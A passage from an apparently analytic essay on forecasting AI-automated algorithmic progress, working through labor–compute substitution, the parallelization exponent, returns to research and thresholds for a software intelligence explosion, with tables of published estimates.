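S = q · U^α + (1−q)

Gundlach and colleagues attributed 88% of the gains to scale-dependent changes. If all of those gains were a by-product of larger runs, q would be 0.12, and doubling labor would speed up algorithmic progress by 5% instead of 41%. That estimate is too pessimistic, because someone had to invent the Transformer before larger runs could increase its benefit, and more researchers might find the next such design sooner. Gains from better data may also depend less on scale.

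### How well the replies hold up

Davidson replies that companies may not need experiments near the size of their best models, because they can extrapolate from smaller ones. In Whitfill and Wu's notation, AI that extrapolates better raises x, which would help even if labor and frontier experiments were perfect complements (σ = 0). If AI doubled x and supplied enough labor to use the extra experiments, progress would be twice as fast on the same chips. So a σ of zero limits progress only if AI is no better than people at learning from small runs.

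The Transformer gives this reply some support. Its advantage was already growing between 10^15 and 3×10^16 operations, so researchers could have spotted the trend with runs millions of times smaller than those at the frontier. Methods that need a capable model show no such trend at small scale, but a company that already has such a model can often test them by adapting it, which takes much less compute than training a new one. The reply is weakest for changes to the main training run that show no benefit until the run is large.

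Davidson also expects abundant labor to produce better ideas and better choices of experiment. The interviewees disagreed about this. One thought that competent researchers already choose experiments nearly as well as the noise in their results allows. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so choosing more of those could greatly speed up progress. If so, a limit on the number of experiments limits progress less. The AI Futures Model reflects this by multiplying the whole output of experiments by research taste, so its ceiling of 15 applies only to gains from coding.

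The estimates from other industries deserve little weight, for reasons Davidson gives. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, while automated research could change it by a factor of thousands. They measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them faster or smarter. Long-run estimates also tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because people find new ways to use whatever is plentiful.

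| Source of the estimate | σ | Highest possible S with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments | About 0 | 1 |
| Whole economies | 0.45 to 0.87 | 1.8 to about 100 |
| US manufacturing | 0.7 | 5 |
| Davidson's judgment for AI research | 0.83 to 1 | 32 to no limit |
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 2.58 | No limit |

But these objections don't favor a σ of 1 either, because nobody has observed research with thousands of times more labor per chip. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganize their work, and so reach the higher long-run value of σ, within days or weeks. They could plan a reorganization that fast, but they would still need experiments to check that it produced better results, and those experiments would run no faster than before.

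Davidson derives his own range for ρ from how much he thinks unlimited, superhumanly capable labor would speed up software progress. He finds a speed-up of less than tenfold implausible, and one of less than 30-fold somewhat implausible. With equal weights on labor and compute, this puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. The inference depends on those weights. The AI Futures Model's ρ of −0.155 lies within his range, but the model gives labor a weight of only 0.34, so unlimited labor can speed up progress at most 15-fold.

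He adds that Forethought's earlier assumption that ρ is exactly 0 was probably a little too high, but that the difference matters little until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude. The formula suggests it matters sooner. After their discount for duplicated effort, Davidson and Houlden's automated researchers equal 231 times the original labor, which gives an S of 15 when ρ is 0. Even weak complementarity, with ρ at −0.2, would halve their estimate to 7.5.

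Greenblatt replies that compute has grown by far more orders of magnitude than labor since 2012 without either becoming worthless, which is strong evidence against a low σ for raw compute. Suppose σ was 0.7, the two inputs mattered equally in 2012, and compute has since grown by eight orders of magnitude and effective labor by two. Another 1% of compute would then raise research effort by less than 0.003%, and no company would spend billions of dollars for so small a gain. With σ at 0.9, the increase would be about 0.18%, which fits what companies pay for compute much better.

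Compute also became much cheaper over this period, so companies would have bought more of it per researcher even if the two were complements. Compute's share of spending is more informative, and it didn't fall. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 depends on the same fact, so it shouldn't count as independent support for Greenblatt.

Davidson accepts Greenblatt's argument about raw compute but considers it weaker for frontier experiments. His answer for those is that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, even though the world can now run fewer of them than ten years ago because training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI chips. This is suggestive, but the number each company can run may not have fallen. A company that spends 100 times as much on each model can still spend half that amount on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the model's size. The number of researchers has also grown,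 and some of the measured progress may have come from the larger training runs.

Finally, Davidson argues that a company needs only one way around the bottleneck. It could work on training data, the software that lets a model use tools, or adapting existing models to new tasks, all of which take less compute. But progress on one part of AI development can be limited by the others. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a model needs two training processes, each accounting for half the cost. If AI made one of them almost free, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would be fast for a while and then stall, unless AI also began to improve the other process.

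Despite these disagreements, the forecasts overlap. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware. Ho, who expects strong compute bottlenecks, puts the chance of that much software progress in a year at about 15%.

### Measuring substitution directly

A randomized trial could avoid the main problem with the historical data, which is that prices, wages and training runs all changed together. Whitfill and Wu plan to run such trials, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. If compute is assigned at random, a difference in teams' results can't come from the better teams having received more of it.

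The differences between teams would have to be large. With equal weights, doubling labor raises research effort by a factor of 1.41 if σ is 1 and 1.38 if σ is 0.7, a difference too small for any realistic trial to detect. Increasing labor tenfold raises research effort by a factor of 3.2 if σ is 1 and 2.4 if σ is 0.7. Cutting a team's compute by 90% would be just as informative and much cheaper, since only the ratio of labor to compute matters. The team would keep 32% of its normal pace if σ is 1 and 24% if σ is 0.7.

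*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also proposes scaling studies, because a trial at one scale wouldn't show whether experiments have to grow with the best models. Researchers could test the same set of ideas in small, medium and large runs and record how often the ideas that worked best in the small runs also worked best in the large ones. If they usually did, x would be high and raw compute would be closer to the right measure of what research needs. AI companies probably already have much of this evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide experiment compute between areas of research and how this changes over time.

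A survey of managers would be cheaper, but questions about doubling inputs would not measure σ precisely. A manager might expect 1.4 times the progress from doubling researchers alone and 1.3 times from doubling compute alone. An answer of 1.82 times for doubling both would then imply a σ of 1, while an answer of 2 would imply about 0.55 and an answer of 1.7 about 4. A difference of 0.3 in one guess would separate strong complements from strong substitutes. Asking about tenfold changes would spread the answers further apart, but few managers have seen one input change that much while the other stayed the same.

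## How much parallel researchers add compared with faster ones

AI mostly adds research labor by running many copies of the same model. A company with ten times as many researchers makes slower progress than one whose researchers work ten times as fast, even if neither is short of chips. Modelers represent this difference with the parallel exponent, λ. They disagree about its value and where it belongs in the equation.

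### Why more people help less than faster people

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with ordinary production. A manufacturer who doubles the workers, machines and land can double output by repeating the same process. But if two research teams do the same work, they discover the same algorithm, and the second discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can work on different useful problems at the same time and then combine their results.

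Each added parallel researcher tends to contribute less as the staff grows. A thousand research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times each. Someone also has to divide up the work, pass on results and fit everyone's changes into one model. Some steps also have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many people are available.

Making the same staff ten times as fast avoids most of these losses, and each step starts sooner because the thinking before it takes a tenth of the time.

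If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers contribute as much as the original staff would if they worked 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as fast. The next table repeats this calculation for other values of λ. Its third column then applies Greenblatt's α of 0.55 to account for a fixed supply of experiment compute.

| λ | Speed-up of staff worth as much as ten times the researchers | Algorithmic progress multiplier | Increase in staff that matches a doubling of speed |
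|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0x | 1.5 | 10x |
| 0.5 | 3.2x | 1.9 | 4x |
| 0.7 | 5.0x | 2.4 | 2.7x |
| 1 (no loss) | 10x | 3.5 | 2x |

### Where λ goes in the equation

Some modelers raise all research effort to the power λ, and others raise only the number of researchers to it. With experiment compute fixed, both methods give N^(αλ) for extra researchers. Their results differ when researchers also get faster.

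Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper applies λ in two different ways. Its estimate of the initial speed-up from 30 copies of each researcher thinking 30 times as fast applies λ only to the copies, which gives 15. But its equation for how software improves applies λ to all research effort, so faster thinking counts the same as more copies. With the same λ of 0.6 and α of 0.5, that equation would give 900^0.3, or 7.7.

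Applying λ only to the number of researchers makes more sense for a one-off speed-up. If λ applied to all research effort, a company whose people and chips all ran twice as fast would progress only 1.5 times as fast, instead of twice as fast. Applying λ to all research effort is easier to defend for Davidson and Houlden's later feedback loop, where they measure every software improvement by the number of extra copies that would be equally useful.

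### Estimates of λ

Growth economists usually take λ to be between 0 and 1, and models of AI research use a range of figures.

| Source | λ | Applied to | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 takeoff model | 0.7 | All research input | Judgment |
| Davidson and Houlden | 0.6 | Number of copies | Judgment |
| AI Futures Model | 0.5 | Quantity of coding labor | Judgment |
| *GATE* | 0.4 | Research labor | Development of one chess program |
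| Ho and Whitfill, average of three fields | 1.40 | Research labor | Counts of authors and gains in efficiency |

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated the 1.40 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. Taken literally, it means that ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast, so researchers would help each other far more than they got in each other's way. More likely, λ includes some of the effect of compute, which grew rapidly in the same years and which the equation leaves out. Chan and colleagues warn that growth in compute biases such estimates of the returns to research upward. They add that the number of people publishing in a field is an imperfect measure of research labor, which could bias the estimates in either direction.

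Without the 1.40, the figures range from 0.4 to 0.7, so ten times as many researchers would be equivalent to a speed-up of 2.5x to 5x. The range is plausible, but three of the four figures are judgments and the fourth comes from a single program.

The choice of λ can shift forecasts by years. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* reports that lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 in Davidson's 2023 model delays full automation by about five years under the model's best-guess settings. The delay is only about two years under its aggressive settings, since AI reaches full automation much sooner anyway. A λ of 0.1 is extreme, because doubling research effort would then speed up progress by just 7%.

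### Why history doesn't reveal λ

Suppose research effort R grows steadily and algorithmic efficiency A also grows at a steady rate. In the Jones equation, the growth rate of A is θ · A^(−β) · R^λ. It can stay constant only if the gain from more effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

λ · (growth rate of R) = β · (growth rate of A)

The data therefore determine only the ratio λ/β, which equals the growth rate of efficiency (A) divided by that of research labor (R). In Tadepalli's baseline, research labor grows about 2.4x a year and efficiency about 2.5x, so λ/β, the ratio of their logarithms, is 1.07. A λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.28 fits these figures, and so does a λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.65. But if a company suddenly had ten times as many researchers, progress would be twice as fast with the first pair and five times as fast with the second.

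Davidson and Houlden allow for this in their simulations by sampling αλ and the returns to research, r, independently and calculating β from the two. A draw with a high αλ then gets a high β as well, so it still fits the historical evidence about r.

Researchers could separate λ from β by suddenly changing the number of workers and measuring progress before the easy ideas run out. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. This would show when extra agents start to duplicate work or take more effort to coordinate than they save, and whether better coordination tools postpone that point. The experiment would be easier with AI agents than with people, since a company can copy an agent but can't hire a thousand identical researchers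 for a week. However, the result would apply only to AI agents working on one kind of problem, and λ would look high if that problem allowed many independent improvements.

### The ability to use many researchers as a technology

A constant λ implies that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, even when there are already millions of researchers. Trammell finds this implausible. He argues that a field can productively use only so much research effort at any given time, and that raising this limit takes better tools for dividing, coordinating and combining work, which he calls parallelization technology.

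In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of R, the research inputs, and P, the amount of inputs that parallelization technology can absorb. So min(R, P) replaces R in the Jones equation. The ordinary equation holds while R is below P, but once R reaches P, more researchers add nothing until parallelization technology improves.

Suppose a company's tools let it use at most 100 times its present number of researchers. With λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the ordinary model gives an algorithmic progress multiplier of 7.7 for 900 copies of each researcher at human speed. With the 100-fold limit, the multiplier stops at 4.

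Trammell expects two bottlenecks in AI research. The first is that training runs and experiments contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make each one finish sooner. The second is that a million AI researchers are useful only if they can learn from each other's results and make plans that don't overlap.

AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the existing ones know. Trammell therefore thinks P could jump when AI takes over research. He gives Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work together on a project, as an example of parallelization technology. But P would still be finite, and the number of AI researchers could grow quickly enough to reach it.

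What happens then depends on how fast P grows:

- If P grows at least as fast as research inputs, the ordinary model's forecast still holds.
- If P grows more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates without limit, but the explosion comes later.
- If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress permanently faster, but the pace doesn't keep rising.

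For example, suppose a company is already at its limit, the number of AI researchers it can run doubles every three months, and P doubles every six months. After a year it can run 16 times as many researchers but use only four times as many. With αλ at 0.3, the extra labor makes progress 1.5 times as fast, whereas without the limit it would be 2.3 times as fast.

Trammell thinks these limits have usually constrained progress less than a shortage of researchers has, and he doesn't conclude that they will prevent or even delay an intelligence explosion. He calls the growth of parallelization technology important and says hardly anyone has studied it. His argument is a good reason to distrust a constant λ when labor grows a thousandfold, but it doesn't provide a value to use instead. Chan and colleagues make the related point that economists have checked these equations against growth of a few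 percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

### Testing the slow corporations argument

Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment about SlowCorp and NormalCorp includes a third company, AutomatedCorp, whose research is fully automated. All three companies use the same total compute.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
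| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Nobody above the median | Typical of a frontier AI company | All world-class |
| AI chips (Nvidia H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp's AI workers think 50 times as fast, so one calendar year is like 50 years to them. The chips seem to them to run 50 times more slowly, so 10 million chips feel like 200,000.

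Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would make as much progress as SlowCorp in a tenth of the time or less. The increase in worker speed from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar to that from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and the increase in the number of workers is larger. They therefore expect AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times.

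A fixed-power function assumes the symmetry between gains and losses of labor that the inference depends on. If α is 0.55, λ is 0.6, and differences in ability are ignored, NormalCorp progresses about 15 times as fast as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp about 31 times as fast as NormalCorp. Under a CES function with σ at 0.5, NormalCorp is 73 times as fast as SlowCorp, but AutomatedCorp is only 2.2 times as fast as NormalCorp. Someone who believes that labor and compute are strong complements can therefore accept that SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp and still expect little speedup from automation.

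Greenblatt and Lifland reply by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and whose best AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. If these aliens ran the same thought experiment, a workforce like ours would be close to their AutomatedCorp. They would be wrong to conclude that faster and better researchers would hardly help. People have no better grounds for that conclusion unless they have a specific reason to expect a nearby limit, such as direct evidence that labor and compute are strong complements.

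A critic objected that SlowCorp would do badly largely because AI companies have adapted to their present mix of people and chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and no established way to use them, and a normal training run for a leading model takes longer than the one week SlowCorp has. The critic argued that if companies had always faced these constraints, they would have made training far more parallel and automated much more of the routine experimentation. The critic still expected SlowCorp to be slower than NormalCorp, but by less than people imagine.

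This weakens the argument because it makes the loss from having less labor look smaller. But AutomatedCorp could adapt too, so its eventual gain might be larger than its first-day gain. How long adaptation takes then matters, and the thought experiment gives no way to estimate it.

Another reader thought a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a 20-fold one, because work is hard to divide and large projects are hard to manage. A defender of the argument replied that the workers at AutomatedCorp are also 50 times as fast. Even with a λ of 0.4, about the lowest value the defender had heard of, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to another fivefold increase in speed. So the case for a large speed-up depends much more on faster thinking than on the number of copies, and a low λ weakens it less than a low α does.

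### When better researchers aren't equivalent to more researchers

All these calculations treat an AI researcher as interchangeable with some number of human ones. Tadepalli's example of students who could never replace Alec Radford shows the problem with this, which also arises when AI is better than any person. A critic of Davidson and Houlden's model argued that a few months into an intelligence explosion, AI might make advances in a month that no number of human researchers could make in that time. For example, an AI that had understood the whole internet might easily find many ideas that no one before it could have reached. Past data on how human researchers ran out of easy ideas would then be a poor guide to what the AI could find.

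Davidson agreed that much of the progress would probably come from smarter AI. He and Houlden account for this by asking how many extra copies would be as useful as a small gain in ability. They estimate that doubling training efficiency is as useful as two doublings of the number of copies. They base this on toy machine-learning experiments, which suggested 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5.

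They then assume that the same exchange rate holds at every level. In Davidson's illustration, a researcher one standard deviation more productive makes progress 1.5 times as fast as an ordinary one and is worth three of them. At that rate, a genius who made progress ten times as fast would count as about 500 ordinary researchers. Davidson concedes that ordinary researchers might never match the genius, however many there were. But he argues that two unrealistic assumptions roughly cancel out. The model converts ability into copies, and it lets extra copies help without limit. Together these amount to assuming that each further gain in ability helps as much as the last.

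That is a reasonable defense if most of the "copies" in the model represent better AI. It doesn't apply to a forecast in which the number of agents grows but their ability stays the same. The exchange rate is also uncertain. When Davidson checked it, his parameters implied that AI trained with ten times the effective compute would make research four times as fast, while a calculation from survey answers gave only 2.2 times. He concluded that he might have given too much weight to ability.

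Other models separate researchers' ability from their number. The AI Futures Model does this with research taste, and Tadepalli does it by dividing research into tasks. In his model, extra copies of an AI help only with the tasks it can already do. Under his central estimate of how easily one task can replace another, unlimited copies of an AI that could do half of all research tasks would multiply effective labor by at most 5.9. If it could do 90% of them, the limit would be about 370. He still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a single task, an assumption he finds easier to accept there than for research as a whole.

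Counting copies overstates what many limited AI systems can do and understates what a few exceptional ones could do. Two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* said in a note for METR (2026) that the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress is the most uncertain relationship in their analysis.

### What fast and numerous AI agents supply

AI agents supply both kinds of labor multiplier at once. Running more of them gives a parallel multiplier, and running each of them faster gives a serial one, at least for work that doesn't have to wait for people. If N is the increase in the number of workers and v the increase in their speed, and their ability is unchanged, the equivalent serial multiplier is

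U = v · N^λ

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers if AI as good as an expert researcher cost no more to run than current models. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10^13 tokens, or fragments of text, a day, and AI models working on research tasks for up to eight hours produced about 500,000 tokens each. Chan and colleagues think the estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

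The effect of that labor depends on how the company divides it between more agents and faster ones. Suppose each agent generates 100 tokens a second around the clock. Each then does as much in a day as 17 researchers, and the company can run about 1.2 million agents. If the company previously had 2,000 researchers, it now has about 580 times as many workers, each 17 times as fast. Total labor has grown 10,000-fold, but with λ at 0.6 this is equivalent to a serial multiplier of only about 785. The multiplier is about 120 with λ at 0.3 and about 1,500 with λ at 0.7. Time spent waiting for experiments would reduce all three multipliers.

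A forecaster who starts from a count of agents or tokens therefore has to apply λ, the discount for duplicated work, before using the fixed-power rule. A serial multiplier, as Greenblatt defines it for Redwood Research, already includes this discount, so applying λ to it would discount for duplicated work twice.

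## How long a speed-up lasts as ideas get harder to find

The formula U^α gives the speed-up at a single moment. If a company kept the same labor multiplier for ten years, its speed-up would shrink, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

### A permanent step in research effort

In the Jones equation, algorithmic efficiency grows at the rate

g = θ · A^(−β) · R^λ

If research effort R grows steadily, g settles where λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A, so

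r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

This ratio is the returns to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. On a steady path, cumulative input grows at the same rate as current input. If r is 0.5, a field has to double its cumulative research input twice to double efficiency once.

Solving the first equation for A gives its level on the steady path:

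A = (θ/g)^(1/β) · R^r

Suppose for now that labor is the only input, and that AI multiplies it by U permanently while the staff keeps growing as before. Efficiency A doesn't jump immediately, so at first it grows U^λ times as fast. As A rises above its old path, the factor A^(−β) slows its growth. By the time A is U^r times as high as it would have been, growth has returned to its old rate, and the ratio stays at U^r from then on.

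For example, suppose r is 1 and efficiency would triple every year without AI. Doubling research effort eventually yields one extra doubling of efficiency. At 3x a year, a doubling takes ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years, so the company ends up about 7.6 months ahead of where it would be without AI, however long it keeps the AI.

How soon it gets there depends on β. The equation makes A^β grow in proportion to accumulated R^λ, so t years after the step the ratio of A to its old path is

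[U^λ − (U^λ − 1) · e^(−βgt)]^(1/β)

where g is the old growth rate. The table applies this to a doubling of effort with two pairs of parameters, both of which make r equal to 1.

| Time since effort doubled | Pace relative to old path, λ = β = 1 | Lead in months | Pace relative to old path, λ = β = 0.5 | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 3.9 | 1.29 | 2.1 |
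| 1 year | 1.20 | 5.6 | 1.20 | 3.5 |
| 2 years | 1.06 | 6.9 | 1.11 | 5.3 |
| 5 years | 1.00 | 7.5 | 1.02 | 7.2 |
| Eventually | 1 | 7.6 | 1 | 7.6 |

The algorithmic progress multiplier, S, doesn't fade in this example. If the company switched off its AI after five years, its progress would immediately slow by a factor of U^λ. But its speed advantage over a company that never had AI shrinks over time. So a company could have a large S while its algorithms improved no faster than they did years earlier.

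The lasting gain is smaller if the supply of experiment compute is fixed. Multiplying labor by U then multiplies research effort by only U^α, so efficiency ends up U^(αr) times as high as it would otherwise have been. With α at 0.55 and r at 1, doubling labor eventually adds about 4.2 months of progress instead of 7.6.

To stay at twice its old pace, a company needs a labor multiplier that keeps rising. If labor is the only input, U has to grow as fast as research effort was already growing, so in the example it has to triple every year. In Kokotajlo's mid-2026 estimate, the multiplier for coding labor grows about that fast. It starts at 2 and its excess over 1 doubles every five months, so it reaches 6.3 after a year. But the estimate covers only coding, and research also needs compute.

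### The objection that AI 2027 describes a one-time jump

A critic of AI 2027 objected that even a fivefold increase in OpenAI's effective research labor would give it only a one-time jump worth about a year of algorithmic progress. The critic pointed out that algorithms had improved at a fairly constant rate for years while the number of researchers grew enormously.

The size of the jump is about right. If r is 1 and efficiency triples every year, five times the labor eventually adds 1.5 years of progress when labor is the only input, and about ten months when α is 0.55.

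However, the 5 in AI 2027 is a progress multiplier, which Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated after allowing for limited compute. The labor gain behind it is much larger. Even a one-time jump in efficiency can be big enough to matter. If progress starts out S times as fast, efficiency eventually ends up S^(1/β) times as high as it would have been without the speed-up. With β at 0.315, the AI Futures Model's central value, an initial S of 5 eventually adds the equivalent of 4.7 years of progress at 3x a year, about 2.2 of them in the first year. With β at 1, the total gain is 1.5 years.

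The objection also assumes that AI stops improving after the jump. In AI 2027, the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 and then 250 as better algorithms produce better AI. The steady historical trend doesn't rule this out, because the Jones equation predicts constant progress from a growing workforce for any positive β. The critic is right that a fixed labor multiplier can't produce the scenario. It requires each improvement in AI to add enough research labor to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next one.

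### When better algorithms supply more labor

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* works out when that happens, for the simple case in which AI does all the research and labor is the only input. R is then proportional to A, because more efficient software runs more AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

g ∝ A^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up as A rises only if λ is larger than β, which is why the threshold for r is 1. If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential. If r is above 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time under the equation, although physical limits would stop it first.

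Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition in their Forethought report with a company whose AI researchers each write one paper a month. The company starts with one AI researcher, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, which lets it run a second. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the company needs 2, then 6, then 18 papers. The workforce only doubles each time, so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the number of papers needed.

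Progress can be fast for a while even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year.

r determines whether the doublings get shorter or longer, and λ affects how quickly their length changes. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues combine their average λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they find that progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. With the same r and a more plausible λ of 0.5, the tenfold acceleration would take about 3.7 years. It would also require efficiency to improve about 15 million-fold, compared with less than 400-fold in their calculation, so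 progress would be much more likely to run into physical limits before becoming ten times as fast.

### How experiment compute raises the bar

If research also needs experiment compute and the company has a fixed number of chips, a doubling of A no longer doubles research effort. Under the fixed-power rule, effort grows only as A^α, so progress accelerates if αλ is larger than β, or

r > 1/α

With Greenblatt's α of 0.55, r has to be above 1.8 for progress to keep accelerating indefinitely on the same chips. The threshold is 3.3 if α is 0.3, and 1.4 if α is 0.7. If σ is below 1, research effort can only grow so far on those chips, and no value of r is high enough. If σ is above 1, compute matters less as AI labor grows, and the threshold falls back towards 1.

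The value of r needed for progress to accelerate also depends on how much labor better algorithms supply. If each doubling of A is worth c doublings of labor, progress accelerates when c·α·r is above 1. Davidson puts c at about 2 for training efficiency, counting smarter AI as well as more copies. At an α of 0.55, that would lower the r needed from 1.8 to 0.9.

Published values of r therefore aren't always comparable. In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, r already includes the compute share and the value of smarter AI, so their median of 1.2 should be compared with a threshold of 1. An r that measures the returns to all research input together has to exceed the higher threshold.

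### Estimates of r

The best data come from the chess program Stockfish. Its developers test every proposed change and record how much playing strength improves. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and used the number of tests as the measure of research input. It estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the data are consistent with a value slightly above 1. Tests use computing power as well as developers' ideas, so 0.83 is closer to the return on all research input than to the return on labor.

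Other fields have only an average rate of progress over several years. Researchers compare that rate with the growth in the number of people or papers in the field. They start from a broad range of plausible values and update on effectively a single data point. Ho and Whitfill did this for three fields of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals.

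| Field | r, Epoch AI | r, Ho and Whitfill |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | – |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) | 1.26 (0.73 to 2.09) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Between 1.2 and 1.9 (0.38 to 2.71) |
| Language models | – | 1.89 (1.07 to 3.21) |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | – |

For comparison, a well-known estimate for the whole US economy is 0.32. Returns in software seem unusually high, but there are several reasons to doubt the exact figures.

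Fields borrow from each other. The Transformer, for example, uses residual connections, an idea inspired by work on computer vision, but a count of papers on language leaves that work out. Including neighboring fields would raise the estimate of r if they grew more slowly than the field being counted, and lower it if they grew faster.

A bigger problem is the rapid growth of compute over the same years, which biases r upward. But most estimates also omit post-training, a large source of recent gains, and this biases r downward.

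The estimates also mostly measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute it takes to run a model, but the vision estimates measure training efficiency, and Epoch's reinforcement learning estimate measures how much data a system needs.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r without counting papers. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7x a year and its staff about 2.3x, while algorithms became about 3x as efficient each year. Ho and Whitfill put compute's share of research at two thirds, so research input grew about 3.2x a year and r is about 0.96. With chips fixed, only labor's one-third share counts, so αr is 0.32. The same adjustment puts all their other central estimates below 1, including the 1.89 for language models.

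That result depends on assumptions that forecasters disagree about. The next table keeps OpenAI's growth in staff and compute but changes the labor exponent, the growth of efficiency and the value of smarter AI. Progress accelerates on fixed chips if the number in either of the last two columns is above 1.

| α | Growth in efficiency per year | Better algorithms supply proportionally more labor (c = 1) | They supply twice as many doublings (c = 2) |
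|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3x | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 1/3 | 10x | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 0.55 | 3x | 0.57 | 1.1 |
| 0.55 | 10x | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The usual figure of 3x a year for algorithmic progress implies that the speed-up fades unless smarter AI counts for a lot. Anson Ho's own more recent guess of 10x makes acceleration much easier to reach. The published central values of 1.2 to 1.9 are therefore weaker evidence about what would happen with chips held fixed than they appear, because the answer can change with an assumption that none of those estimates tested.

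### How strong the feedback is now

All of these conditions assume that AI already does the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether today's AI, working alongside people, improves research enough for progress to accelerate with no growth in staff or compute. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates if the product is above 1:

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency)

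They set the first, r, at 1 because efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and chips. For the third, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Across models, each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same.

There is almost no direct evidence for the second quantity, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how high it would have to be. They find that each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

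The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies at that time hadn't established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Even if that figure is right and the whole gain came over those 16 points, productivity rose by only about 9% per point. A doubling of efficiency would then have raised research effort by about 48%, less than the doubling of effort needed for the next doubling of efficiency.

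The 9% figure should be adjusted down because the fourfold gain is a labor multiplier. With α at 0.55, it raises research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% a point. But 9% is also an average, and the effect of each point has probably grown. If half of the fourfold gain, on a logarithmic scale, came with the last four points, those points were worth about 19% each, which is above the threshold. Chan and colleagues cite this analysis and think gains from newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

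The threshold is no more certain. If efficiency grows 10x a year while research effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. The uncorrected 9% would then exceed it, though the 5% would not. The calculation is good evidence that AI had not made progress self-sustaining on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about the latest models.

It also assumes that better algorithms keep improving capability when training runs stop growing. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which an algorithm helps only if the company has enough training compute to use it. Capability would then stall if compute stopped growing, even if algorithms kept improving. But they add that researchers may have favored methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute. Researchers who knew compute was fixed might look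 for methods that suit smaller runs.

More copies of the same AI may not keep the feedback going either. METR had agents work on speeding up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Their returns fell much faster than those on human labor. If AI research in general is like this, a lasting acceleration has to come mainly from better agents rather than more of them.

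### Separate conditions for efficiency and capability

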